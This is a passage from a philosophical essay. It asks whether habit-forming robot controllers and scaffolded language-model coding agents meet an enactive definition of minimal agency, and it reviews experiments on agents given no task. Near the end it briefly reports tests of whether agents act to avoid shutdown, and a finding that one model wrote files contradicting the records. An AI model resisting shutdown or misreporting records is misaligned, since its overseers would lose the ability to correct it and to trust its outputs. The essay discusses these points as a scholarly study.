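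3. A second influence pulls the state towards the node itself, so a robot that drifts slightly off a familiar path tends to return to it. The controller averages the influence of all nearby nodes, and heavier nodes count for more.
4. Each node steadily loses weight, and gains it when the robot's state comes close again.

The last step decides which habits survive. With *w* for a node's weight and *r* for the distance between the node and the robot's present state, on a scale where every sensor and motor runs from 0 to 1, the rule is

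dw/dt = −1 + 10d, where d = 2 / (1 + e^(1000r²))

When the robot's state coincides with the node, d is 1 and the node gains 9 units of weight per unit of time. The gain and the loss cancel when d is 0.1, at a distance of about 0.054, and beyond that distance the node loses weight.

Suppose a habit takes the robot round a loop, and on every lap the robot's state stays almost exactly at one node for 3 time units and is far from it the rest of the time. The node gains 30 units of weight per lap and loses 1 for every time unit the lap takes. If a lap takes 20 time units, the node ends it 10 units heavier. If something in the environment slows the robot so that a lap takes 40, the node ends it 10 units lighter, and if this continues, the habit will eventually stop guiding the robot. The limit is a lap of 30 time units, a number that is not written in the program. It plays the same role as the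 4 units of nutrient did for the leaking cell.

Under Egbert and Barandiaran's equations, a habit is a little less precarious than they conclude. They reason that its nodes fade if anything prevents the robot from performing it. A new node's influence does fall from 1 to about 0.54 after 400 time units without a visit, and to about 0.15 after 1,000, but the controller averages over nearby nodes, so only their relative weights matter. If all the nodes in a region have faded equally, a robot that strays back there will at first move just as it used to, and will lay down fresh nodes as it goes. An old habit can therefore revive after any length of time, unless newer habits outweigh it. A later version of the controller prevents this once the nodes' weights reach zero, because they then have no influence.

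### What the robots did

In the first experiment of 2014, the robot could only move along a line with a lamp on it. For 20 time units a separate program moved it back and forth on one side of the lamp while the medium recorded. When the medium took over the motor, the robot kept oscillating at about the same speed, width and distance from the lamp. At time 35 the experimenters moved it back to its starting point, and it soon returned to the pattern. Some patterns cannot be learned this way. A robot trained to make wide oscillations for ten seconds and then narrow ones could not reproduce the switch, because nothing in its sensor or motor states indicates when to switch.

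The second robot had two wheels and two light sensors, and moved in a square arena. For 100 time units, one of three training programs drove it straight towards the lamp, towards it with a wiggle, or away from it. Every 50 time units, the experimenters put the robot in a random place with random motor settings. Long after training ended, robots still moved in the way they had been trained to. The behaviour outlasted the period in which unvisited nodes would have lost nearly all their influence, so performing it must have maintained the nodes.

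In the third experiment, nobody trained the robot. The experimenters filled the medium with 5,000 nodes laid along 100 random walks, then repeatedly set the robot down at random and let it run for 100 time units per run. It settled into a small number of repeated movements, such as a square path with rounded corners around the lamp. Other random starts produced different sets of movements, some of which kept the robot away from the light. Some habits were temporary. In one, the robot moved in tight loops, each bringing it slightly nearer the lamp, until it reached a region of states where a different habit took over.

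These results are stronger evidence of emergence than of individuality. A habit includes the nodes, the movement and the regularities of the environment that bring the robot back to the same states, so its boundary does not coincide with the robot's body. In the third experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran sorted the paths into five groups by eye, so whether two similar loops counted as one habit or two depended on their judgment. The robots were also very simple, with two or four dimensions of sensorimotor state. Egbert and Barandiaran expect that with more dimensions a robot will find it harder to return to earlier states, which would make it harder for a habit to sustain itself.

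Their own comparison of habits to convection cells raises a further doubt. Convection cells fail the definition because they cannot control the heat they depend on, and a habit that merely recurs as long as conditions allow would fail too. Their paper leaves open whether one habit is enough for agency or whether agency requires a set of habits that regulate one another.

### Does a habit meet the three conditions?

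Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, reviews the 2009 definition, particularly how interactional asymmetry and normativity bear on each other, and applies it to self-maintaining patterns in a simulated robot with this kind of controller. He argues that specific structures in the simulation qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to environmental changes in ways that benefit their own viability.

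The candidate for the individual is thus a pattern of activity in the robot, not the robot itself. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022), which uses a very similar controller, explains the reasoning. A node persists only if the robot's state regularly comes close to it. The robot's path depends on the nodes, which control the motors directly and affect the sensors through them. The nodes therefore produce the movement that preserves them. This mutual dependence is operational closure, and it is precarious because unvisited nodes disappear. The habit is viable as long as the weights of its nodes stay above zero.

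Adaptation has to benefit the habit, whether or not it benefits the robot or its owner. To identify the kind of adaptation, Egbert compared it with the two kinds of chemotaxis. The comparison is a good one because a habit's responses might just happen to preserve it, like those of a bacterium with fixed sensors, or they might depend on how well the habit is doing. The 2022 controller partly fits the second kind. Where there are few live nodes, the motors change at random, and as the robot reaches a region with more of them, the nodes take control of the motors. The modelled bacteria searched similarly, wandering while their catalyst was low and settling where it was high. But the bacterium's search restores the reaction that had slowed, whereas a robot that wanders out of one habit may end up in another and leave the first to fade.

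Asymmetry is the hardest condition to apply. In the 2009 equations, an agent changes some condition of its coupling, such as the openness of a cell's channels. For a habit, the natural choice for that condition is the set of node weights, which determines how the robot will respond to what it senses. The environment affects the weights only through the robot's sensorimotor state, as the equations require. But the weights are also part of the habit, so it is harder to distinguish what modulates from what is modulated than it is in a cell, where the reactions are separate from the channels.

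The 2022 robots had no task. Some could see a moving source and others could hear it, to test whether the kind of sense affects which habits form. The visual robots' sensors responded most strongly when the robot was near the source and facing it. The auditory robots' sensors registered only how fast the robot was approaching the source or moving away. One visual robot developed a habit of pursuing the source and a second habit of driving in squarish loops that avoided it. A third habit formed at about time 250 and did not recur until about time 1,250, when a few performances reinforced its nodes enough for them to last almost to the end of the run. How long a habit can go unused and still recur depends on the program's rates of fading and reinforcement.

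This robot and its auditory counterpart showed the most varied behavior of the ten in each group, and some of the others soon settled permanently into one pattern. The main comparison used 50 robots of each kind. The two kinds had the same motors and controller, but their distributions of motor states were more alike within each group than between groups (p = 0.011). The senses had therefore influenced which movements could become self-sustaining.

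*Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* draws on this to distinguish solving a problem from having one. A self-driving car that takes a hungry passenger to a restaurant solves a problem, but the problem is the passenger's. A bacterium searching for food both has the problem and solves it. On this view, the robot's habits also have a problem of their own, which is to recur often enough to persist. This problem is very thin, because the only norm is that the behaviour should continue, and nothing about the robot's circumstances makes one habit better than another except that it lasts.

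### Networks of habits and patterns with bodies

Critics within the enactive approach similarly objected that these models were too minimal and that artificial agents need networks of habits. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) tries to provide such a network. Its example is bouncing a basketball, which involves pushing the ball down, preparing for its return, and receiving it. Each movement has to leave the hand and the ball in position for the next.

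The robot's controller likewise consists of linked units, only one of which is active at a time. Each unit stores past paths that led from its range of starting states to its range of final states, and uses them to generate movement. Another mechanism strengthens or weakens those paths according to whether they support the whole sequence. A new movement can therefore count as bad for the network even if it is easy to repeat. A robot with this controller learned a standard object-discrimination task by exploring at random and repeating whatever had helped.

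Researchers had previously tackled this task by artificial evolution, in which a program breeds robot controllers and keeps those that score best. The robot has to satisfy the designer's score, but a low score does not damage the processes that generate its behaviour. Barandiaran describes this as a split between the processes that establish a norm and those that follow it. The network model narrows the split, since the robot needs no outside score during learning and adjusts only to what its own network requires. But the experimenters specified the network's structure beforehand, so they had chosen the organisation that the behaviour was to preserve, one suited to the task.

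The bacterial model left aside the problem of an individual whose boundary nobody drew. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) took it up in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, using cellular automata on a grid that contains no body at the start. An automated search for diverse outcomes found patterns that move, hold together and get around obstacles, with a robustness that Hamon and colleagues found surprising. Such a pattern can fail by breaking up while the squares it passed through remain, and in that respect it has a better claim to individuality than the simulated bacterium. Its claim to normativity depends on whether its movement changes when it is close to breaking up or it merely has a shape that survives most collisions.

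### The objection that the programmer wrote the decay

In all the models of habits, the designers decided that unused nodes would fade and visited ones would recover. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* states that its designers engineered the controller to make past paths more likely. A critic can say that the precariousness of such a habit is no more its own than the alarm setting was the tank's. The programmer could set the rate of fading to zero and the robot would go on moving as before with nothing at risk, whereas nobody can switch off a cell's decay in this way.

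One reply is that the programmer wrote the rules of the medium but not the habits, and that cells did not write the laws of chemistry either. No one specified the untrained robot's rounded square around the lamp, and the limit of 30 time units in the example above follows from how long one particular loop stays near its nodes. This reply accounts well for the content of the norms, but less well for why there are any. The designers wanted habits, so they gave the medium a general tendency to repeat whatever has happened, which chemistry lacks. Self-sustaining patterns are therefore much less surprising in the medium than in a pond, although once they exist they depend on their own activity, as the theory requires.

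The comparison with the tank also favours the habit. The tank's valve and controller are unharmed when the level falls below the engineer's setting, whereas a habit disappears when its laps become too long. If the programmers had made reinforcement half as strong, the limit in the example would have been 15 time units instead of 30, but a habit that exceeded it would still have disappeared. So the programmers influence where the limit lies, as a pond's temperature influences how much food a cell needs, but the habit's own survival depends on staying within it.

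A harder version of the objection is that nothing in a simulation physically runs down, because a computer does no less work to lower a number than to raise it. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* concedes that the robot's body is not at stake, and would not be even if someone built the robot. It argues that the mapping from sensing to movement and "its fading structural stability" are at stake instead. Anyone who ties autonomy to metabolism, as Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno do, will find this unsatisfying, because the computer itself has to carry out the fading. The definition, however, requires only that the processes would stop without one another's support, so the critic needs a further argument that norms require physical decay. Barandiaran's later requirement that genuine agents exist far from equilibrium goes some way towards that position.

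A simulation used as a proof of concept has to show that a set of rules is enough to produce a certain organisation, so it is not a defect that somebody wrote the rules. The habit models show that self-maintenance and norms of persistence can occur together without chemistry and, if Egbert's 2018 argument is right, that adaptation can accompany them. Claiming that the simulated system is an agent is a much bigger step, because a simulated bacterium consumes no real sugar. The step is smaller for habits, because a habit is a pattern in how a robot moves, and a real robot running the same program would move in that way.

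An experiment could make it matter less that the programmer set the rate of fading. If a researcher raised the rate during a run, an ordinary habit would survive only if its laps were already short enough. A habit that responded by shortening its laps would be coping with the change as a cell copes with warmer water.

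## Design analysis: what the construction of language-model agents implies

The habit models have rules designed to favour self-sustaining patterns. Developers built language models to produce useful text, so any self-maintenance in a language-model agent would be a by-product. We can look for it by checking what each part of the agent depends on.

### The verdict on language models

Barandiaran and Almendros analysed the design of ChatGPT and similar models in a 2024 preprint, published in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* in 2025. They conclude that a language model fails the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fails the interactional asymmetry condition.

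A language model fails the individuality condition because it neither produces nor sustains itself. People build it and keep it running, and its parameters don't change when it answers a question. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard even to say what "the system" would be. It could be the text, which the model converts into a matrix of numbers and transforms step by step, or the fixed series of operations that transforms it. It could also be the hardware, but that works the same way whatever it computes and isn't harmed by computing nothing.

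The model fails the normativity condition because nothing is at stake for it. Training reduces a loss function, which measures how far the model's output is from what the developers want. The developers choose this measure, and the model does not use it after training. Barandiaran and Almendros also cite as evidence that a model can often find errors in its earlier output if asked, but never "realizes" a mistake otherwise. This is now outdated, because developers train models to check their own steps, as the same paper describes, and a coding agent that receives an error message will usually revise its edit without human prompting. But detecting errors is not enough for normativity, since an engineer's tank can also detect that its level is wrong. The stronger part of the argument is that the model is no worse off after a mistake, and better checking does not change that.

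The design analysis is less negative about interactional asymmetry. A language model on its own is reactive, like a ball that a prompt pushes downhill. It carries no internal state from one reply to the next, so if a user asks it to think of a number and keep it secret, it has nowhere to keep the number unless the software writes it into hidden text. However, each token the model adds affects the tokens that follow, and a scaffold makes this effect much stronger. Barandiaran and Almendros say that models can then partly escape their downhill course "by rewriting the landscape they roll through".

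Barandiaran and Almendros call the language model an "interlocutor automaton". An automaton carries out long sequences of operations without supervision, but does not define its own identity or norms. The model is an interlocutor both because it can take part in a conversation and because it stands between its user and the human writing it learned from. They distinguish an operation, whose function someone outside defines, from an action, which the agent itself defines. Booking a flight can be either, and they use "task" to cover both.

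Barandiaran and Almendros also argue that language-model agents' errors pile up without a person to catch them, and that these agents score far below humans on tests of long tasks. An agent that got each of 100 steps right with a probability of 0.98, and never corrected itself, would complete all of them only 13% of the time. These remarks are out of date. One test they cite as easy for people and hard for models is ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best model scored about 0.5% when the full test came out in March 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness that September. Barandiaran and Almendros treat performance as an open empirical matter and base their verdict on how the model works, so an agent that never made a mistake would fail their conditions for agency for the same reasons.

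### A coding agent at work for a day

Their analysis deals mainly with the model and less with what a scaffold adds. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to replace an outdated date-handling library throughout a large repository, tells it all the tests must pass, and leaves. The scaffold lets the model read and edit files and run commands. It also keeps a notes file that the model can add to, and puts the file at the start of the context at every call.

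The figures are invented. The instructions and notes take up 20,000 tokens of a 200,000-token context window, and each cycle of the control loop takes about a minute and adds 2,000 tokens. The window is full after 90 cycles, at half past ten. The scaffold then has the model write a summary of 10,000 tokens and discards the text it covers, which leaves room for another 85 cycles. By five o'clock the agent has run 480 cycles, and the record of the early morning has been summarized five times.

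At least five things could be "the system": the model's weights, a single call to the model, the running session, the scaffold with its memory, or the whole deployment, including the people who operate it.

### Which candidate would run down?

The closure clause requires processes that would run down without one another, where running down means decaying and not merely stopping. If someone removes a clock's spring, the hands stop, but a new spring will set them moving again a year later. If a cell's metabolism stops, its membrane decays. A bacterium can also restart after a year in a laboratory freezer, but only because freezing halts its decay along with its repair. The clock's hands would not decay in a year even without freezing.

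The weights are a file of numbers and contain no processes. The file stays on a disk whether or not anyone uses it. The same weights may serve thousands of sessions in a day, and a copy on another machine works as well as the original.

A single call is at least a process, in which each operation provides the input for the next. But if the sampling step failed, the model could still compute probabilities, since the weights and the server would be ready for the next call. A call also ends by itself, usually within minutes, without any failure.

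The running session consists of the context and the cycle of calls and tool runs that keeps changing it. It undergoes something like decay, because its own activity uses up the context window, and without summaries it would halt at half past ten. The model writes the summaries and the summaries make further calls possible, so these two processes enable each other. But a halted session does not disintegrate, because its text stays in storage, and anyone can shorten it the following week and resume the session.

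Particular patterns in the session are more fragile. If the agent discovers that the database tests time out unless it runs them separately, but does not put this in the notes file, the rule lasts only as long as each summary repeats it. A summary is likely to repeat it because the agent has been running the tests separately, which the agent does because the rule is in its context. If one summary omits the rule, the agent may go back to running all the tests together, and the next summary would then be unlikely to mention it. The runner's habits in the earlier example supported one another in much the same way, with her body as a background condition; here the background conditions are the model and the scaffold. A session could thus contain a self-sustaining pattern that nobody designed, like those that Egbert and Barandiaran's robots developed. Such a pattern would be a very small individual,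 and not what developers mean by "the agent".

The scaffold and memory together are sturdier. Once written to the notes file, the rule stays there until something overwrites it, whether or not the agent follows it. Memory therefore makes the agent more continuous from hour to hour but less precarious. The control program and tools are just as durable, and without the model they fall idle but remain intact. Developers can replace the model with a competitor's and leave everything else unchanged. They also decide what the product includes, so this candidate's identity, like the clock's, is set from outside.

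The whole deployment is the only candidate whose main parts would not last without one another. Servers fail and software goes out of date without engineers, engineers leave without pay, and the pay comes from customers who stay only while the service works. This network is closed and precarious, like the choir that lives on its concerts. *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar "hidden network" behind a model that includes human workers and large technology companies. Barandiaran and Almendros mention in particular the poorly paid people who sort training data and check the model's output.

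However, people do most of the work of sustaining this network, and the coding agent is one of its products. Noller (2025) argues on related grounds that language models belong to extended human agency and are not autonomous moral subjects. The deployment would continue if today's model were replaced, and nobody would notice the loss of this one session. The session could still be part of the network, just as a skin cell is part of a body that survives its loss. But its dispensability does mean that the individual, if there is one, is an organisation that includes paid staff.

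### Interactional asymmetry in a scaffolded agent

In the 2009 equations, p stands for the coupling conditions that the agent can change, and the change depends only on the agent's own state. Most of what the coding agent does is ordinary interaction. It edits a file, which changes the environment, and reads the result, which changes its own state.

Some of the agent's steps change the conditions of its later interaction. At eleven it writes a script that runs only the tests affected by its latest edit, which cuts the wait for test results from four minutes to 20 seconds for the rest of the day. At noon it writes in the notes file that the warnings from one folder are harmless, and from then on it ignores them. Choosing a tool has a similar but smaller effect. The agent can learn what the library's authors intended by searching the documentation, or what the library does by reading the source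 code. Like the diver who leaves the rock, the agent sets the conditions, and the repository and the test suite determine the results.

Barandiaran and Almendros treat a language model's need for a prompt as evidence against its agency. A message also started the coding agent, but the 2009 equations do not require an agent to act without outside influence. They require outside influences to reach p through the agent's state, as the developer's message did and as the sight of the water did for the diver. However, rewriting the landscape is weak evidence of agency, since a river also alters how later water will flow by cutting its bed, and nobody considers a river an agent.

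The condition also requires that the environment does not typically set p, and whether it does depends on the candidate. The weights change nothing. A single call ends before its script has run, so it can alter the terms for later calls but not for itself. The session changes the terms many times during the day, but so does the scaffold, which shortens long test output and discards old text. If the session alone is the system, the scaffold's interventions come from the environment. If the system includes the scaffold, those interventions are its own, and the main outside influence on p is the developer's settings, such as a list of permitted commands.

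The control loop raises a further problem, because it is a fixed program and the 2009 account requires regulation by the whole system. The defensible version of that requirement is only that the state of the whole affects the regulation. The loop meets it for most purposes, because the loop itself determines very little. The model's output determines whether the script is written, and any part of the context can influence that output.

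Some regulation does belong to the loop itself. Suppose the scaffold ends every run after 500 cycles. That limit works like the cell's gate with a built-in setting of 5, since it would stop an agent with one file left to convert as well as one repeating the same steps without progress. The rule that triggers a summary when the window fills has the same fault, because the agent may be halfway through a delicate edit. Developers could fix this by letting the model choose when to summarise.

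A deeper limitation is that the "whole" that affects the model's output is only the whole text in its context. That text normally contains nothing about the server's temperature, the condition of the disk that holds the notes file, or the finances of the company that runs the service. In the model bacterium, the reactions that keep the cell alive influence its steering. The coding agent's choices depend on the job but not on what keeps the agent running, unless someone adds that information to the text, for instance by stating the remaining budget.

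### Four places a norm could come from

The most obvious norm for the coding agent is the developer's instruction that all the tests must pass. The 2009 account accepts outside norms if the individual has internalised them and success or failure affects it. To see whether the agent has internalised this one, suppose the developer writes at noon that she no longer cares about the tests and wants a list of obsolete files. The agent turns to the list and loses nothing by giving up the old goal. To see whether failure affects it, suppose the tests are still failing at five. The weights, scaffold and notes file are in as good a condition as if the tests had passed.

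Dispositions from training are more stable, because they persist when the prompt changes. Whatever its job, the agent may look for existing tests before it edits a function, or refuse to delete a customer database. Barandiaran and Almendros call a trained model "purpose-structured", because it learned from texts that people wrote with purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because later training keeps its output within limits that people find acceptable. The relevant difference between the model and a bacterium is how their actions affect them now, rather than where their dispositions came from. Bacteria did not choose their dispositions either, and one could argue that training did for the model what evolution did for them. But a bacterium that swims the wrong way starves, whereas nobody computes a loss during the coding agent's working day, and an edit that would have earned a low reward in training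 leaves the weights as they are. The company may later train a new model on the record of this run, but that would not change the present one.

The agent also sets subgoals that nobody gave it, such as finishing the date parser before the calendar pages or keeping each test run under 30 seconds. According to *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026), humans mostly specify the end goals of current systems, which are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. These subgoals depend entirely on the developer's goal, and the agent drops them when she cancels the job, even though they seem to fit the phrase "norms that it generates itself".

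Having an agent generate or internalise its end goals would change where a goal comes from or where the system keeps it, but would not make the agent worse off for failing to meet it. *From Text to Life* (2024), which compares language models with artificial life, uses "autotelic" for systems that learn to generate, select and pursue their own goals, and suggests that more autonomous language-model agents might also adapt their own control mechanisms. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) similarly holds that true artificial agency requires internalised structures for goals, identity and self-regulation, among other things. But if a prompt told an agent to choose its own aim, and it wrote in its notes that it would learn everything about beetles, it would be no worse off for having learned nothing by evening.

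That leaves norms that arise from what the system needs in order to continue. If the third summary, at twenty past one, leaves out which folders the agent has finished, the agent may convert some files twice, take its own earlier changes for mistakes and undo them, and by mid-afternoon there may be no organised work left. Nobody wrote a rule that the list of folders must survive, but the requirement follows from how this particular run works, just as the limit of 30 time units followed from the path of one robot's loop. The session therefore has a need of its own, to stay coherent enough to continue, and the agent helps to meet that need when it copies the list into the notes file.

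This is the best case for normativity that the design offers, but the need is subordinate to the task. Once the tests pass, the model produces an output with no tool request and the loop ends. If the session's norm were to continue, finishing the task would work against it. A built-in ending does not settle the matter, since Pacific salmon also work towards spawning, which kills them. But a salmon on its way upriver uses up stored energy even when it rests, whereas the session could stay paused for a month without using anything up. How readily an agent carries on also depends partly on its instructions, as Rodionov found when he changed a single one. Experimenters have tested whether agents act to avoid being shut down, but an agent that does so could be protecting something it needs or repeating what it learned from text about creatures that do.

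### The five candidates against the conditions

| Candidate | Would its parts run down in isolation? | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No: an unused file lasts | No | No: use changes nothing | No: nobody applies the training standard any more |
| Single model call | No: the server and weights are ready for the next call | No | No: it ends before its output takes effect | No |
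| Running session | Mostly no: the text keeps, but patterns in it can fade | Very weak: at most, small patterns that sustain themselves | Partly: it sets many terms of later interaction, and the scaffold sets others | Very weak: it needs to stay coherent, but only for the sake of the job |
| Scaffold plus memory | No: programs and notes last unused | No: developers draw the boundary | Partly: more of the changes are its own, but some follow fixed rules | No: goals come from the prompt or from training, and failure does it no harm |
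| Whole deployment with its operators | Yes: staff, servers and income depend on one another | Arguably yes, through its people | Arguably yes, through its people | Arguably yes, but its norm is to stay in business |

Neither the session nor the deployment is a precarious system that rewrites its own context to survive. The session changes the terms of its interaction, and the deployment would collapse without maintenance, so an argument that switches between them can easily make a language-model agent look closer to minimal agency than it is. Only the session comes close to having a norm about the code, and the norm it nearly has is about its notes.

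### Other reasons for denying that these systems are agents

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, reach a similar verdict in different terms. They call a system "agential" if it is fully autonomous and produces and maintains itself, and they say that arguably only organisms currently qualify. "Agentic" systems, which would include the coding agent, give an impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour and are usually semi-autonomous. Ordinary tools are "non-agentic". The agential category closely matches what the 2009 account calls an autonomous system, but the line between agentic and non-agentic depends on the impression a system makes, and therefore on the observer.

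Gardner and Baulin also recommend describing language models as machines that transform arrays of numbers, because words like "belief" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematics. Barandiaran and Almendros share the conclusion but reject this kind of argument. They point out that human beings are also collections of probabilistic processes at the level of neurons, and argue that the organisation of those processes is what matters.

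Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, rely on a less demanding notion of identity. They argue that we should call something an agent only if an observer can tell it apart from its surroundings, follow it through a single run, recognise it in another run, and describe it without contradiction. Four features of language models make this difficult: the model keeps no record between calls, it chooses its output partly at random, small changes of wording can alter its output drastically, and everything reaches it as text. They start with the simplest possible agent, which makes separate calls with no shared context. Each call leaves only a prompt and a reply, and nothing in them distinguishes the agent from the model, the user's words or the situation the text describes. Adding the earlier conversation to the context makes the replies more coherent,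 but in their view the underlying model is still stateless, and any continuity comes from whoever selects and summarises the text.

The scaffolded agent still has a state, because two sessions with the same weights will respond differently to the same error message when their contexts differ. The point about who manages the text is stronger. If the developer edits the notes file, the agent resumes work with a false record of its past, and it can discover this only if something else in the repository contradicts the notes. Human memory is also open to suggestion, but nobody can rewrite it line by line. Still, a clock meets all four of Perrier and Bennett's conditions. They would probably accept this, since they say the conditions are necessary for agency but not sufficient. A better memory system could also meet them without changing the verdict on individuality.

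Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue from the enactive approach that language models lack a body, participation with other people, and precariousness, all of which human language involves. They compare a conversation with a model to a video game that generates new landscape wherever the player walks. The landscape never ends, but a player who looks closely at any one object soon finds no more detail. They also say that a model is no more a collaborator than clay is for a sculptor.

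Part of Birhane and McGann's argument applies less well to the coding agent. They illustrate it with a ChatGPT exchange from April 2023 that loses its thread, and argue that text generation has no reliable relationship to the real world and no way to form one. The test suite gives the agent such a relationship, at least for the code, because a test can fail even when the model's output confidently predicted a pass. Birhane and McGann's conclusion is also narrower than the question about minimal agency. They deny that language models are linguistic agents in the way humans are, which is equally true of bacteria.

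The argument from precariousness does apply. On this account, the component processes of a living network tend to break it up, and the network as a whole counteracts this. Acting to relieve one tension creates another, as when moving to get food makes an animal hungrier. The coding agent has a backlog of files, but nothing in the agent breaks down while those files remain unprocessed.

### Views that count such systems as agents

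Computational functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief or a goal because of how it responds to input, combines with other states and leads to output, whatever the system is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of someone who reads that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep people dry, and takes one. A language model can make the same inference. It cannot see the rain, but neither can a person who reads the forecast, and although it has no hands, it could message somebody to take an umbrella. On this view the running session is the natural candidate for an agent, since it contains the text that functions as the agent's beliefs about which folders are finished, and it does not matter whether the session would run down.

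Barandiaran and Almendros reply that functionalism cannot distinguish actions, such as reaching for a bicycle, from mere events, such as the wind pushing you towards it. But functionalists seem able to do so by defining an action as an event that a system's goals and beliefs bring about in the right way. An edit that follows from a written diagnosis of the bug would then count as an action, while a file change caused by a faulty disk would not. Functionalism does not require that the goal matter to the system, and the two sides disagree about that requirement.

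Researchers who build these systems often adopt a functional definition of agency for practical reasons. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) admits that the conditions commonly used for agency in AI are much looser than those for human agency. It proposes "functional agency", which requires that a system generate actions, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt. A thermostat generates actions but has no model of their outcomes, because its designers built the physics of the room into it. The coding agent appears to meet all three conditions, since it can predict which tests a change will break and revise a plan that turns out to be wrong.

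*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) sets a stricter standard for agency. In its model, an agent's history, repertoire of possible responses and environment always influence its actions and goals, which in turn change all three. The paper concludes that language models are not agents yet, but that a system could perhaps become one by combining two existing designs, one that gives simulated characters a memory of past events and one that plans and runs chemistry experiments. In a simple form, the coding agent already writes its own history in its notes and extends its repertoire with scripts. It seems weakest at forming goals, because its end goal changes only when the developer changes it.

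Luciano Floridi's "agency without intelligence" goes further. As Barandiaran and Almendros present his view, all entities are informational, and any that can act independently is an agent. The coding agent fits that description well during working hours. Barandiaran and Almendros think the definition is too liberal because it treats any output as an action. They instead describe a language model as collective intelligence without agency, since its abilities come from a vast body of human writing. They concede that if "autonomous agent" means an automatic system that carries out many tasks efficiently, language models with the right extensions may already qualify. The remaining disagreement is over whether "agent" should also distinguish the bacterium from the engineer's tank.

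Chai and Railton do not look for a single threshold. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

- representing the environment, oneself and the available behaviours
- having or acquiring goals
- assigning expected values to behaviours
- selecting and initiating behaviour
- planning and monitoring oneself
- learning from the gap between expectation and result
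- doing all this more or less independently

A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to anchor on a reef ranks low in agency, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either some claim to being an agent. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor Agent rank much higher, although Chai and Railton say that nobody has yet worked out how to understand the "self" of such a system and its unity. They also note that agency does not inherently require external goals, so they regard the present dependence on human instructions as a feature of current products.

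This account explains more about the coding agent than the 2009 definition does, including why the agent can do a day's work that a chatbot cannot. It also gives developers and regulators something to compare, and it suggests a rival explanation of why every natural agent maintains itself. Chai and Railton observe that agency could not have evolved unless the earliest agents solved the problems of survival and reproduction. If so, self-maintenance may be part of the history of agents without being part of what an agent is, and the definition drawn from the bacterium may be wrong to require it.

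The 2009 account's answer depends on how failure affects the system. A sponge larva that never finds a place to settle dies, whereas a vacuum cleaner that never finds the dust still works. None of the seven capacities captures that difference, because they describe only what a system can do, not what happens to it when it fails.

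## Controlled experiments: how scaffolded agents behave

Experimenters can run real agents, change one part at a time and record the results. They mostly measure behaviour, which by itself supports only ascribed autonomy, meaning autonomy as judged by an observer. But an experiment that changes the scaffold while holding the model fixed, or the reverse, also gives some evidence about the mechanism behind the behaviour.

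### Agents with no task

A scaffolded agent normally starts work when somebody sends it a request. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed the request. His program called the model again after each reply and passed it the whole history, so each reply became a note for the next cycle. The agent could store memories and send messages to an operator, who answered but usually did not start a conversation. Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, for ten cycles per run.

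The agents stayed active in all 18 runs. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. One agent based on OpenAI's o3 chose ant colonies, proposed a routing algorithm with "negative pheromones" that repel instead of attract, wrote a simulation it had no means of running, and found four bugs by working through the code in text. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One based on Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but instead began by rereading its notes. In the other seven runs, the agent mostly wrote philosophy about its own nature. Agents based on GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in every run, while those based on Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in every run.

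Szeider left the topic open but assigned the activity, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that the activity comes from the agent. In his prompt, he described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it "must proactively choose what to explore". The program also called the model again whatever the model wrote, so the agent could not stop.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed agents that could choose to stop in four workplaces made of files, including a hospital's ward planning and a city's participatory budget. Each workplace contained matters awaiting a decision, and only the agent could change its files. Ten models were run 2,400 times in total, for up to 50 turns each, and 1,800 of the runs had an open prompt such as "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 96.9% of the open-ended runs, but in 80.3% they wrote nothing and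 continued until the turn limit. Only 18.7% led to a product or a self-chosen task. When the prompt asked for a summary of the files, 86.0% of the runs produced something, although the agent read the records in only half of them. In an empty sandbox, the rate of self-directed production was similar, at 16.0%, so having real work available made no reliable difference.

The scaffold probably explains a good part of the contrast with Szeider's busy agents, since Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both studies. In Szeider's loop, it filled all ten cycles and sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run. In the workplaces, it produced something in 32.2% of the open-ended runs, typically a single summary, and then stopped. The studies differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

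*Read and Ignore* may also make agents look more passive than they are. The agents could not ask a user questions, and in 32.4% of the open-ended runs the model's reasoning included a statement that it needed an instruction. Many of the models were also small or old. Low initiative is not a fixed property of language-model agents. Kozachek and Srivastava ran a further 600 trials with the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", using Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Sonnet 4 was no longer available. Sonnet 4.5 worked on a pending decision in 87% of its runs, against 3.1% for the other nine models, though in 35% it also wrote a file that contradicted the records.

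Neither study directly tests interactional asymmetry, which depends on whether the agent changes the conditions of its coupling, not on who starts it. An agent in one of the workplaces chooses what to read next, which is a weak example of such a change, but agents spent 27.3% of all turns rereading files they had already opened. A better measure would count changes that affect later interaction, such as a new script or a standing note, and record whether the model or the scaffold made them.

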